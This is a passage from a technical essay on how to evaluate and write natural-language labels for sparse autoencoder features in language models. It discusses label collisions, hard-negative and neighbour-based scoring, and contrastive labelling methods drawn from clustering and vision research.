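McCann did not measure collisions between machine-written labels but expects them to be at least as common. Automated pipelines use fewer examples than a human annotator can, and the usual scores do not reward labels for distinguishing between features. But this expectation looks doubtful for exact matches. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, 2026) searched the dictionaries for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and found over 150 features whose labels mention coffee. Only three had identical labels. Machine-written labels tend to be longer than three words, so they can differ in more ways.

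A better test is whether labels are similar in meaning. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 2,000 features from a single dictionary of the same Llama model, which gives about two million pairs. For each pair, they computed the decoder cosine and the similarity of the two labels. They measured label similarity with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into nearby vectors. They defined distant pairs as the tenth with the lowest decoder cosine, then counted how many of these were also in the tenth with the most similar labels.

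| Who wrote the labels | Distant pairs with very similar labels | Mean label similarity of distant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (Neuronpedia's default labels) | 15.92% | 0.475 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.66% | 0.406 |
| SAEExplainer | 3.74% | 0.383 |

SAEExplainer is a model that He and colleagues trained to write labels from decoder directions, with the features' activations as feedback. If labels were unrelated to decoder directions, 10% of distant pairs would have very similar labels by chance. With the default labels, the share is higher. One possible reason is that the lowest cosines are probably negative, and features that point in partly opposite directions may still share a topic. Another possible reason is vague wording. For example, the default labels for a feature about styling web pages and a feature about database code both begin with "Technical terms related to". SAEExplainer's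 labels mention HTML and CSS for the first, and database seeding and migration for the second.

The 10% cut-off is relative, so the percentages do not measure whether all of a method's labels are too similar to one another. The mean similarities avoid this problem and rank the three methods in the same order. The more distinctive labels also appear to be more accurate. He and colleagues had a language model write sentences from each label, then checked how many raised the feature's activation above half of its recorded maximum. On this layer, the share was 34% with the default labels, 56% with Claude's and 58% with SAEExplainer's.

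All three methods label each feature in isolation, so a better explainer can prevent many collisions without seeing any other feature. Relational labels should get credit only for what they add beyond this improvement. The remaining problem is likely to be among close neighbours, which this measure excludes by design. He and colleagues give one example, a pair of features with similar decoder directions that both respond to forms of "have". The default labels describe one as phrases about possession and the other as the word "have" in various forms. SAEExplainer's labels assign "has" to the first feature, and mainly "have" and "had" to the second. This contrast is clearer, but one pair is little evidence of how often close neighbours get labels that distinguish them.

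### Five coffee features in one layer

Ronge and colleagues tested close neighbours directly, though on a small scale. Layer 18 of the Llama model has five features with labels about coffee, all different and all written by OpenAI's o4-mini. For each label, the researchers chose ten terms that should suit that feature better than the other four, such as "Pinot Noir" for the feature about wine and coffee and "WiFi" for the one about cafés. They recorded how strongly each feature responded to all fifty terms, rescaled the activations to make features comparable, and added them up for each set of terms. Bold figures show each feature's response to its own terms.

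| Feature, by its label | Terms for drinks | Terms for coffee in general | Terms for experiences | Terms for cafés | Terms for cultural significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | **0.48** | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Coffee and related terms | 1.89 | **2.02** | 1.45 | 2.50 | 4.16 |
| Coffee and coffee-related experiences | 3.38 | 1.81 | **0.86** | 2.43 | 2.68 |
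| Cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | **4.18** | 3.35 |
| Coffee and its cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | **1.09** |

The bold figure is the highest in two of the five columns. It would be the highest in all five if the labels were reliable, and random guessing would get one right on average. The feature for coffee-related experiences responds less to its own terms than to any other set.

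Fifty hand-picked terms cannot establish how often features share a label in general, and isolated words are a poor test of features that depend on context. The drinks feature does not activate on "coffee" alone, but it does activate after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison". The phrase before the drink distinguishes it from the other four features, but its label doesn't mention this.

The difference between two features in layer 27 would be easier to describe. One label refers to coffee experiences and cultural practices and the other to coffee and its cultural significance, so a count of exact matches would miss this collision. Both features are active on "arabica", "robusta" and "roastery", but only the first is also active on "espresso", "latte" and "cappuccino". If more examples confirmed this pattern, a label for the second feature could mention coffee beans and roasting and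 exclude espresso drinks.

Ronge and colleagues conclude that descriptions are unreliable and that it is more helpful to look at what features do during steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation to change the model's output. That seems too pessimistic about labels. The drinks feature and the layer 27 pair have differences that a short description could include, and the researchers found those differences using a few well-chosen words.

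### When a shared label is harmless

Some collisions are desirable, because different labels for two features that represent the same concept would suggest a distinction that doesn't exist. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, compared features from separate training runs and found that those with very similar directions often had nearly identical labels. One such pair was for phrases about future events. McCann also says collisions can be benign, for example when a model represents one concept at several layers as part of its processing.

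The same applies to redundant features within one dictionary, which may be concentrated among the most important features. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs and measured each feature's dominance, its average share of the total activation on an input. The most dominant features were more likely to have near-duplicates. When researchers estimate how much each feature contributes to an output, duplicates can split one large contribution into several small ones. A shared label makes it easier to notice the duplicates and add up their contributions. But in a list of labels, duplicates look the same as distinct features that share a vague label.

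Whether a shared label causes harm also depends on the task. If ten features are labeled "she" and the plan is to remove all ten, the shared label causes no difficulty. Marks and colleagues trained a profession classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They then removed the 55 of 67 features in the Pythia circuit that they judged irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, profession accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while gender accuracy fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

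For Gemma, removing 43 of 46 features raised accuracy for profession from 67.7% to only 76.0%, and the classifier needed retraining to reach 95.0%. Some of the removed features may have carried useful information about professions that their labels left out.

Shared labels are a more serious problem when someone has to choose a single feature. Ronge and colleagues found three features labelled "references to coffee", in layers 6, 19 and 29. The three respond differently to the same text about coffee and have different effects when used for steering. The one in layer 29 responds to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and had the model continue a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The layer and index number distinguish this feature from the other two, but a reader can't tell from the label that it behaves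 differently.

McCann recommends reading a claim that a model uses a "plural nouns" feature as a claim about one of the 101 features with that label. This reading is too strict if the claim also gives the feature's location, but a location doesn't explain what the feature does. One can check whether a shared label is harmless by looking for texts that activate only one of two features that share it, and for differences in the features' effects on the output. McCann proposes making a text-based comparison of this kind part of the label's score.

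## How can a score test whether a label singles out one feature?

A label that fits many features can easily pass the usual detection test, because the test's random texts seldom activate the other features the label fits. Stricter tests replace the random texts with hard negatives, which resemble the activating texts but don't activate the feature. Isolated labels do much worse on these. In a November 2026 comparison across eight models, the average score fell from 0.79 on random texts to 0.68 on hard negatives, where 0.5 is chance.

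### Why random texts hide a broad label

Feature B in the invented music example responds to violins, cellos and violas, and its isolated label is "Musical instruments and performance". Suppose a scorer accepts 95 of 100 texts that activate B and rejects 95 of 100 random texts. The detection score is 0.95. If we replace the random texts with 100 texts about guitars and harps, which activate B's sibling C but not B, the label fits them just as well as it fits B's texts, so the scorer accepts 95 and rejects only 5.

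| Label for feature B | B's texts accepted | Random texts rejected | C's texts rejected | Score on random texts | Score on C's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments and performance | 95% | 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Bowed string instruments, not plucked ones | 95% | 97% | 91% | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The random test barely distinguishes the two labels. More random texts would not help much, as a little arithmetic shows. Let $p$ be the share of all texts that activate the feature, and $s$ the share that fit the label without activating it. For a scorer that applies the label perfectly, and a label that covers everything the feature responds to,

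$$\text{loss in balanced accuracy} = \frac{s}{2(1-p)} \approx \frac{s}{2}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{p}{p+s}.$$

If B is active in one text per 10,000 and other instruments appear in nine per 10,000, the broad label loses only about 0.0005 of its score, even though just one in ten of the texts that fit it activates B. A sample of 100 random texts has a 91% chance of including none that mention another instrument. The problem gets worse as dictionaries become wider and features rarer, because $p$ and $s$ both shrink and the score depends only on $s$.

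A detection test that uses random texts as negatives favours broad labels over narrow ones. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature for the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "'stop' after 'don't'" misses half of the feature's uses, and the activating texts in the test would reveal this. The label "the word 'stop'" covers every use but wrongly includes many other uses of the word. Random texts rarely contain these, so the test would mostly miss the error.

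McCann argues formally that if two features have the same label and are active on exactly the same test texts, any score based only on the label and those activations must be the same for both. McCann acknowledges that this is trivial, and it doesn't quite identify the problem. Standard detection misses the difference between features B and C because of how it samples texts. The two features are active on different texts, so a test that included both kinds would expose the broad label.

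There is some evidence of how often real labels are too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an informal check in which language models turned labels into regular expressions, which are exact search patterns. About half of the features had near-perfect labels by this test, with F1 scores above 99.5 out of 100, and the rest had labels that were too broad to varying degrees. The check suits features for particular words better than features for topics, which a search pattern can't easily express. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, researchers judged that the standard pipeline's labels failed for 38% of 50 features in a Gemma 2 dictionary. Some of these labels were too broad, while others failed for different reasons, such as being too narrow or simply wrong.

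### Nearly random features can pass too

Telling activating texts from random ones is so easy that a dictionary can do well on this test without learning good features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained dictionaries with versions whose weights they held at or near random values. They had GPT-4o-mini label 200 features from each dictionary and scored every label on 50 activating texts and 50 random ones. The constrained dictionaries scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones.

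The constraint behind the closest result lets each decoder direction move from its random start until its cosine with that start falls to 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. At that limit, a direction of length 1 has a component of length $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ perpendicular to the start, and training can choose any perpendicular direction for it. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so a component of 0.6 leaves plenty of room to learn a concept. The encoder, which determines when a feature is active, learns as usual.

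Freezing the encoder is a stricter constraint, because a random projection then determines which texts activate a feature. About 30% of the features in one such dictionary still scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues therefore show that a feature can get a good detection score without being well learned, but their strongest results come from features that are only partly random. They used only random negatives, so we don't know whether hard negatives would widen the gap between 0.87 and 0.90.

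### Texts from neighbouring features

In 2024, EleutherAI tried a remedy it called neighbour scoring. For each feature, the researchers found the ten others with the most similar decoder directions and took the ten strongest examples from each. They used these as the non-activating texts in an otherwise ordinary detection test. Balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to about chance, but rose again when they used more distant neighbours.

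The drop is partly an artefact, because the researchers did not remove neighbours' examples that also activated the feature under test. Similar features are often active in the same text. For example, a passage about a string quartet with guitar could activate both B and C. If it entered B's test as one of C's examples, a scorer that correctly accepted it would be marked wrong.

How much could this explain? Suppose the scorer is right 80% of the time on both kinds of text, and a fraction $c$ of the supposed negatives actually activate the feature. The measured score is then

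$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.8 + 0.8(1-c) + 0.2c\big] = 0.8 - 0.3c.$$

If half of the negatives are false, the score falls to 0.65. It reaches 0.5 only if all of them are false, which seems unlikely across ten neighbours. The labels were therefore probably too broad as well, though the experiment can't show by how much. The score recovers with more distant neighbours, but either cause could explain this, since those neighbours have less similar meanings and also share fewer texts.

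*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes a cleaner version of the test. For each feature, the researchers collected up to 50 activating examples, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 hard negatives, on which the feature was inactive but another with a similar decoder direction was active. One language model wrote the labels and a second judged how likely each example was to activate the feature. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one. It needs no cut-off between yes and no, and 0.5 is again chance level.

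The table gives results for 100 randomly chosen features per model, with Qwen2.5 32B writing the labels and Mistral Small judging them.

| Model | Width of dictionary | AUROC, random negatives | AUROC, hard negatives | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3,072 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.076 |
| Pythia 160M | 3,072 | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.082 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 8,192 | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.105 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9,216 | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.124 |
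| Gemma 2 9B | 14,336 | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.158 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14,336 | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.119 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 16,384 | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.112 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16,384 | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.144 |

Every score falls but stays well above chance, so isolated labels do contain some information that separates a feature from its neighbours. This makes EleutherAI's result look too bleak. When the two language models swapped roles, the average fell from 0.76 to 0.68, a smaller drop than with the original roles, but to the same level.

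Hard negatives also change the comparison between models. Gemma 2 9B leads GPT-2 by 0.08 on random texts, but the two are level on hard ones. Most of the Gemma labels' apparent advantage came from ruling out unrelated text. Scores fall least in the two narrowest dictionaries, which fits the idea that wider dictionaries contain more similar features, but the wider dictionaries also belong to larger models. All eight dictionaries are narrow by current standards, and I expect a bigger fall at 131,072 features, though these results don't test that.

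The figures also apply only to ordinary features. In several of the models, many of the features with the largest effects on predictions together reconstruct one dominant direction in the activations instead of tracking a clear concept. For the 100 most important features in Pythia 1.4B, labels scored 0.55 on random texts and 0.48 on hard negatives. Because the random score is near chance, the low score on hard negatives is little evidence of whether the labels single out one feature.

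### Close sentences and generated texts

Hard negatives can also come from similar sentences instead of from another feature. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use sentence similarity to find close negatives, then test whether these falsify the label. With this method, they found that existing labelling approaches tend to produce labels that are too broad and to overlook features with several meanings.

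They also divided each label into components and used a tree-based explainer to refine it over several rounds. Both changes improved label quality. Components seem well suited to features with several meanings, since a single phrase must either describe only one meaning or be vague enough to cover them all.

Close sentences can reveal that a label is missing a condition even when no other feature is involved. A sentence about a bus stop refutes the label "the word 'stop'" for EleutherAI's example feature, whether or not the dictionary has a feature for bus stops. But it doesn't identify a feature that a reader might confuse with this one. McCann draws the same distinction between close sentences, which penalise labels that fit too many texts, and neighbours' texts, which penalise labels that fit other features, so a label can pass one test and fail the other.

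A language model can also write texts from the label, a test that He and colleagues used to compare explainers. This is closer to a direct test of precision, because the texts will cover the whole range of a broad label. Given "Musical instruments and performance", most models would write about pianos and guitars as well as violins. EleutherAI tried this with ten texts for each of 300 labels from a GPT-2 dictionary of about 131,000 features. For a significant fraction of the labels, none of the ten texts activated the feature.

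He and colleagues give two examples of such failures. Neuronpedia's label for feature 1943 describes web development instructions, and texts written from it did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer identified the Dart programming language and specific objects such as "package:flutter", and texts written from that label activated the feature strongly. For feature 31936, Neuronpedia's label is about third-person singular verbs, while SAEExplainer's is about the word "Hates" in film titles. Neuronpedia's label is better described as far too broad than as a hallucination, the term He and colleagues use, because "hates" is a third-person singular verb.

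The writer of the generated texts may cover only the most obvious part of a label's range, or may fail to produce the context that a feature needs. When a text fails to activate the feature, the result doesn't show which other features fit the label. Generation is useful for finding overly broad labels, but finding collisions still requires neighbours' texts.

### Scores based on pairs of features

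McCann turns the comparison with neighbours into a score. For a feature $f$, let $D(f)$ be the $k$ features most similar to it. For each neighbour $g$, draw a text $t^+$ on which $f$ is active and $g$ is not, and a text $t^-$ on which $g$ is active and $f$ is not. A language model, the judge, reads only $f$'s label and estimates the probability $J$ that each text activates $f$. The discrimination score is the share of pairs that it ranks correctly, averaged over the neighbours:

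$$S_{\mathrm{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g \in D(f)} \Pr\big[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big]$$

The test excludes texts that activate both features, which removes the fault in EleutherAI's experiment. A label that fits $f$ and $g$ equally well should score about 0.5 for that pair, even if it scores well on random texts. McCann has not run the test, and some details need attention first.

One is that the formula, as written, gives no credit when the judge rates both texts equally. If the judge could only rate texts yes or no, both texts would get a yes for a shared label, and the score would be near 0 instead of 0.5. Giving half a point for a tie, as is usual for AUROC, would solve this.

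The average can also hide neighbours that the label fails to separate from its feature. Suppose a label scores 0.95 against each of six neighbours and 0.5, which is chance, against two others. The average is $(6 \times 0.95 + 2 \times 0.5)/8 = 0.84$, which looks respectable despite the two failures. Reporting the lowest score next to the average would reveal them.

Nested features are a more serious problem. If a parent feature A is active on every instrument, no text activates its child B without also activating A, so the required $t^+$ doesn't exist. The score therefore can't compare a child with a parent that is always active when the child is, in either direction. If absorption has made the parent inactive on some of the child's texts, pairs do exist, but they represent only the parent's exceptions. A simpler one-sided test would work for the child's label. It would compare any texts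 that activate the child with texts that activate only the parent. The hard negatives in the massive-activations study are of this second type.

McCann estimates that a test with eight neighbours and four pairs per neighbour takes roughly 32 times as much work as a single detection score. This looks like an overestimate, because 32 pairs require at most 64 judgements, while the detection test that Paulo and colleagues use has 200 texts per label. The figure makes sense only if a detection score takes one judgement. The main extra work is finding neighbours and collecting texts that activate one feature without the other.

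McCann's second proposal, collision-adjusted detection, needs no extra judgements. It divides the ordinary detection score by the number of features with the same label, $|C(f)|$:

$$S_{\mathrm{adj}}(f) = \frac{S_{\mathrm{det}}(f)}{|C(f)|}$$

If "plural nouns" scores 0.95 and applies to 101 features, its adjusted score is 0.009.

This measure is easy to evade. McCann counts only identical labels, so an explainer could avoid the penalty without adding any information by writing "plural nouns" for one feature, "nouns in the plural" for the next and "plural forms of nouns" for a third. Grouping labels by meaning would prevent this but requires a cut-off for similarity. The penalty is also badly scaled. A label with a score of 0.95 that applies to two features drops to 0.475, below the 0.5 that a useless but unique label would score by chance. The penalty also treats harmless duplicates the same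 as real confusions. Collision-adjusted detection may do as a quick warning about a set of existing labels, but it would be a poor target for training an explainer.

### Which features count as neighbours?

The result of any test based on neighbours depends on how one chooses the neighbours. McCann expects labels to rank in a similar order whichever way one chooses, but nobody has checked. The three main similarity measures find different kinds of neighbour, which is a good reason to doubt that the rankings would agree.

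| Measure | What it needs | What it finds well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | The dictionary's weights | Features that add similar vectors | Features with similar triggers but different directions |
| Activation overlap | Activations on a large set of texts | Features that are often active together | Siblings that divide a concept cleanly, and small children of large parents |
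| Label similarity | Labels for the whole dictionary | Features that a reader could confuse | Similar features with misleadingly different labels |

Decoder cosine is the most common way to find features that might be confused, and it takes the least compute. Kim and colleagues use it in DECODE, a visual tool for checking features and labels, to choose pairs for a person to compare. The default cut-off is a cosine of 0.40, low enough to include borderline cases, and users can change it. But two features can be easy to confuse without having similar directions. The "short" feature that absorbs part of "starts with S" has a low cosine with the direction for that letter, so a search by cosine could easily miss it.

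McCann uses activation overlap, measured by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of texts on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. This works poorly for some of the most important cases. For example, the features for uppercase and lowercase "L" are never active on the same token, so their overlap by token is zero. Measuring overlap by passage would help, since many passages contain both letters.

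Jaccard similarity can also mislead when one feature is active on many more texts than the other. If a parent is active on 1,000 texts and its child on 50 of them, their similarity is 0.05, about the same as for two loosely related features that are each active on 1,000 texts and share 100. At the other extreme, features with a similarity near 1 are active on almost the same texts, which leaves few pairs for a discrimination score to use.

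Choosing neighbours by label similarity comes closest to the reader's problem, and it can find confusions between features that are far apart in the dictionary. EleutherAI suggested using label embeddings to find counterexamples. But the neighbours then depend on the labels being tested. A rewritten label gets new neighbours and new test texts, so its score may improve only because the test has become easier.

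A sensible compromise is to combine the features nearest by decoder cosine with those nearest by label, then remove texts that activate both the target feature and a neighbour. Anyone comparing two wordings of a label should fix the neighbours and texts beforehand, because otherwise an explainer could raise its score by writing labels that resemble fewer other labels.

### Is the label at fault, or the feature?

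A label can fail to distinguish a feature from its neighbour because the label is too vague, or because the two features have no describable difference. Kim and colleagues show a pair in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary, features 13143 and 13256, that both activate on tokens starting with "sta". If the boundary between two such features is arbitrary, no short label can separate them, and a score of 0.5 is the correct result. In DECODE, a person judges which cause applies by reading examples of both features side by side.

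Another test uses the examples without a label. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) adapts a task called intruder detection. A person or language model sees five short texts, four of which activate the feature, and has to find the one that doesn't. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On 105 features from dictionaries for SmolLM2, a small open model, people found the intruder in 64% of trials, and in 78% when the activating texts came from the top of the feature's activation range. A third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, so a language model can do most of this testing.

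Their alternative takes less compute. It uses an embedding model, instead of a large language model as judge, to check whether a new activating text is closer to other activating texts than to random ones. Existing embedding models did this badly until Paulo and Belrose fine-tuned one.

These results show that people can recognise a pattern in most features from examples. They don't show that people can separate a feature from its neighbours, because the intruders come from texts that activate any other feature. For feature B, a typical intruder might be about tax law. Drawing the intruder from the nearest neighbours instead would give a counterpart to the discrimination score that doesn't use labels. If readers could pick out a guitar text among four violin texts but the label couldn't separate them, the label would need rewriting. If readers failed too, the features might be redundant,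 or might differ in a way that short texts don't reveal, such as their effect on the model's output.

The texts would need careful highlighting. Paulo and Belrose highlight the active tokens in activating texts but random tokens in the intruder, so a reader might spot some intruders by their oddly placed highlights. Stored fuzzing tests have a similar flaw, and Chen proposes fixing it by marking negatives by the same rule as positives, but has not built such a test. This is easier when the negatives come from neighbours, since one can highlight the tokens on which the neighbour is active.

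Yes-or-no tests also can't distinguish features that are active on the same texts with different strengths. Zhang and Wang created 80 artificial features, each with two candidate explanations that agreed about which scenes activate the feature but disagreed about which of two scenes activates it more. Their scoring rule, DAME, beat yes-or-no detection by 0.42 at identifying the correct explanation. It beat a rule based on a few discrete levels of strength by only 0.12, so most of the gain came from considering strength at all.

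If two near-duplicate features differ only in how strongly they activate, a label could describe the difference correctly and still be hard for a scorer to confirm. When Paulo and Belrose used five texts that all activated the same feature, Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak example among very strong ones 51% of the time. It found a strong example among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than chance.

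## How is a label written so that it separates a feature from its neighbours?

The explainer writes a contrastive label by comparing texts that activate a feature with texts that activate a similar feature instead, and describing the difference. So far, researchers have measured benefits from contrastive examples only in vision models. SAEExplainer has produced clearly sharper labels for language-model dictionaries, but it learns from each feature's own activations and does not compare features with their neighbours.

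### The procedure, applied to "has" and "have"

The "has" and "have" features that He and colleagues use as an example are 9706 and 18653 in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. Feature 9706 seems to respond to "has", and 18653 mainly to "have" and "had". Neuronpedia's default labels for both fit "She has a car", so a reader couldn't tell from the labels which feature would be active.

A contrastive procedure for this pair would have five steps. (The example sentences are invented, and He and colleagues did not run this procedure.)

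1. Choose the neighbours. Feature 18653 qualifies by decoder cosine, and a search for similar labels might add others.
2. Collect texts that activate only feature 9706, such as "The house has a garden", and texts that activate only feature 18653, such as "They had two dogs". Leave out texts that activate both, such as "She has what they have". Sample from each feature's whole activation range, and hold back half of the texts for the last step.
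3. Show both sets to the explainer, marking the active tokens in the same way in each.
4. Ask for a property that the first set has and the second lacks, and request several candidates.
5. Test the candidates on new sentences, then score the best one on the held-back texts.

The explainer can easily find the wrong difference. "Has" always goes with a singular subject, while "have" often goes with a plural one, so the explainer might describe feature 9706 as active on verbs with singular subjects. New sentences can show which description is right:

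| Sentence | Active feature if the word matters | Active feature if the subject's number matters |
|---|---|---|
| The house has a garden. | 9706 | 9706 |
| The houses have gardens. | 18653 | 18653 |
| Does the house have a garden? | 18653 | 9706 |
| The house had a garden. | 18653 | 9706 |

A similar test could improve SAEExplainer's labels for the pair. Both labels mention possession or existence, which doesn't separate the features. If "She has left" activates feature 9706 as strongly as "She has a car", the mention of possession or existence is also wrong. The labels could then be just "the word 'has'" and "the words 'have' and 'had'".

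The new label should do better than the old one on the held-back texts and about as well on ordinary detection, which tests whether it still covers the feature's whole activation range. If the second step finds hardly any texts that activate only one of the features, the features may be redundant and need no contrast.

Writing such labels need not cost much. Paulo and colleagues show the explainer 40 examples for each feature, at an estimated $200 per million features. Adding five texts from each of eight neighbours would double the number of examples and roughly double the cost. Finding the texts and retesting the labels would take more work.

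### Precedents in clustering and captioning

The same idea appears in older work on grouping documents. Stanford NLP Group's *Cluster labeling* distinguishes cluster-internal labels, which depend only on the cluster, from differential labels, which depend on how it differs from other clusters. In one example, the title of the most central document in a cluster about oil was misleading because it referred to Hurricane Dolly. Articles about the storm were in the cluster only because it had affected oil prices.

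One differential method chooses words by mutual information. Let $U$ be 1 if a document contains a given word and 0 if not, and let $C$ be 1 if the document belongs to the cluster and 0 if not. Then

$$I(U;C) = \sum_{u,c} P(u,c)\,\log_2 \frac{P(u,c)}{P(u)\,P(c)}.$$

With equal numbers of documents inside and outside the cluster, a word scores 0 bits if it appears in 90% of both groups, and 1 bit if it appears in every document inside and none outside. The Stanford NLP Group recommends adding a penalty for rare words, because a rare word can be distinctive without representing the cluster as a whole.

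Image captioning has a version that can produce whole phrases. Vedantam, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision*, wanted captions that distinguish a target from a similar distractor. Their method needs only an ordinary captioning model, which gives the probability $p$ of a caption $s$ for an image $I$ and a class. It chooses the caption that maximises

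$$\lambda \log p(s \mid c_t, I) + (1-\lambda)\log\frac{p(s \mid c_t, I)}{p(s \mid c_d, I)} \;=\; \log p(s \mid c_t, I) - \alpha \log p(s \mid c_d, I),$$

where $c_t$ is the target class, $c_d$ is the distractor and $\alpha = 1-\lambda$. The second form shows that the method simply penalises captions that would also suit the distractor. For a black-throated blue warbler, the ordinary caption began with its white belly. When the distractor was a black and white warbler, the method suppressed "white" and mentioned the blue throat.

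The formula also applies to features if an explainer can estimate how well each label suits a feature and its neighbour. The table uses invented probabilities for three candidate labels for feature 9706, with the best score for each $\alpha$ in bold.

| Candidate label | Probability for 9706 | Probability for 18653 | Score, $\alpha=0$ | Score, $\alpha=0.5$ | Score, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
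| Forms of "have" | 0.30 | 0.40 | **−1.20** | −0.75 | −0.29 |
| The word "has" | 0.20 | 0.02 | −1.61 | **0.35** | 2.30 |
| Has has the has | 0.001 | 0.000001 | −6.91 | 0.00 | **6.91** |

With no penalty, the broad label scores highest. A penalty of 0.14 is enough for "The word 'has'" to score higher. At full strength, nonsense scores highest because it is even less likely for the neighbour than for the target. Vedantam and colleagues warn that too strong a penalty produces repeated words and bad grammar, but they found a middle range that works in practice.

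A method called MILAN applies a similar formula to neurons in vision models. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. They choose the description $d$ with the highest pointwise mutual information with $E$, the set of image regions that most activate the neuron:

$$\mathrm{pmi}(d;E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d).$$

MILAN scores a description $d$ by its log-probability given the neuron, minus $\log p(d)$, where $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use the description for any neuron. Subtracting the full second term produced awkward phrases, so MILAN multiplies it by 0.2. On four networks, the resulting labels agreed with human descriptions better than ordinary captions did, by 0.01 to 0.08 on a similarity score that ranged from 0.27 to 0.38. The subtraction discourages generic labels, but it does not specifically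 favour labels that separate a neuron from its nearest neighbour.

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) comes closer to the procedure for "has" and "have". Its system, VisDiff, gives captions from two image sets to a language model, which proposes differences. VisDiff then ranks the proposals using CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. This two-stage design is useful because the explainer's first answer may describe an accidental difference.

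### Contrastive examples in vision models

The most detailed test of contrastive examples is *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (April 2026), in which Bouanani, Berend and colleagues labelled 200 features of an SAE trained on a CLIP image model. For each of the nine images that activated a feature most strongly, they found the most similar image on which the feature's activation was below average. They showed both sets to a vision-language model and asked for three concepts that were in all the images in the first set and none in the second.

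Of the 600 contrastive labels, 529 were distinct, compared with 390 when the explainer saw only activating images. The contrastive labels were also longer, at 13.1 characters instead of 10.7, which makes exact repeats less likely even if the labels are no more accurate. They tracked activations better with all but one of the explainer models. Their CLIP similarity scores improved slightly, rising by 1.0% for the activating images and falling by 0.6% for the contrastive images.

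Bouanani and colleagues then tested the labels by generating images from them and measuring how strongly the features activated. They added the new labels to a fixed vocabulary of class names and chose the best match for each unit. The figures are mean activations as percentages of each unit's maximum, with standard errors of about 1.5 to 2.1 points.

| Units | Fixed vocabulary | With labels from activating images | With contrastive labels |
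|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features, TopK | 57.2 | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| SAE features, standard penalty | 34.7 | 35.2 | 35.3 |
| ResNet-50 neurons | 34.4 | 39.1 | 41.2 |
| ResNet-101 neurons | 37.1 | 41.4 | 41.7 |

Contrastive labels add about 2 points in two rows and almost nothing in the other two. Most of the improvement over the fixed vocabulary comes from free-form labels of either kind.

These results use a selection method called contrastive semantic projection, which also uses the similar images. Let $\phi^+$ and $\phi^-$ be the CLIP embeddings of an activating image and its contrastive partner, both scaled to length 1. The method removes part of what they share:

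$$\mathbf{v} = \phi^+ - \gamma\,\langle \phi^+, \phi^- \rangle\,\phi^-$$

The method averages these vectors over the image pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and chooses the label whose embedding best matches the average. For one feature, other methods chose "spider" or "garden spider", while this method chose "spider web", which activated the feature far more strongly. The contrastive images contained spiders and insects but no webs.

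Subtraction can also remove the correct label. Ordinary methods correctly labelled one feature "elephant". Its contrastive images showed other animals in the same habitat, so full subtraction ($\gamma=1$) suppressed everything to do with animals and produced "elephant tree", a plant. Half-strength subtraction recovered "African elephant".

The danger grows as the two sets become more alike. In a test on images of skin lesions, the average cosine between them was 0.96. At that cosine, full subtraction leaves a vector $\sqrt{1-0.96^2}=0.28$ times as long as the original, and much of what remains may be noise. With contrastive labels available, the correlation between label match and activation was 21.6% with full subtraction and 25.3% with half-strength subtraction. An SAE feature and its near-duplicate would pose the same problem.

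The study doesn't show whether similar images work better than random ones as negatives, because it compared prompts with contrastive images only against prompts with no negatives. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*. They used GPT-4.1 to label SAE features for synthetic faces, microscope images of tissue and satellite images. The table shows how well the labels predicted activations on new images, as F1 scores where 50 is chance.

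| Non-activating images shown to the explainer | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | **68.4** | **69.6** |
| Similar real images (better of two methods) | 59.7 | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| Generated counterfactuals | **67.2** | 60.5 | 65.2 |

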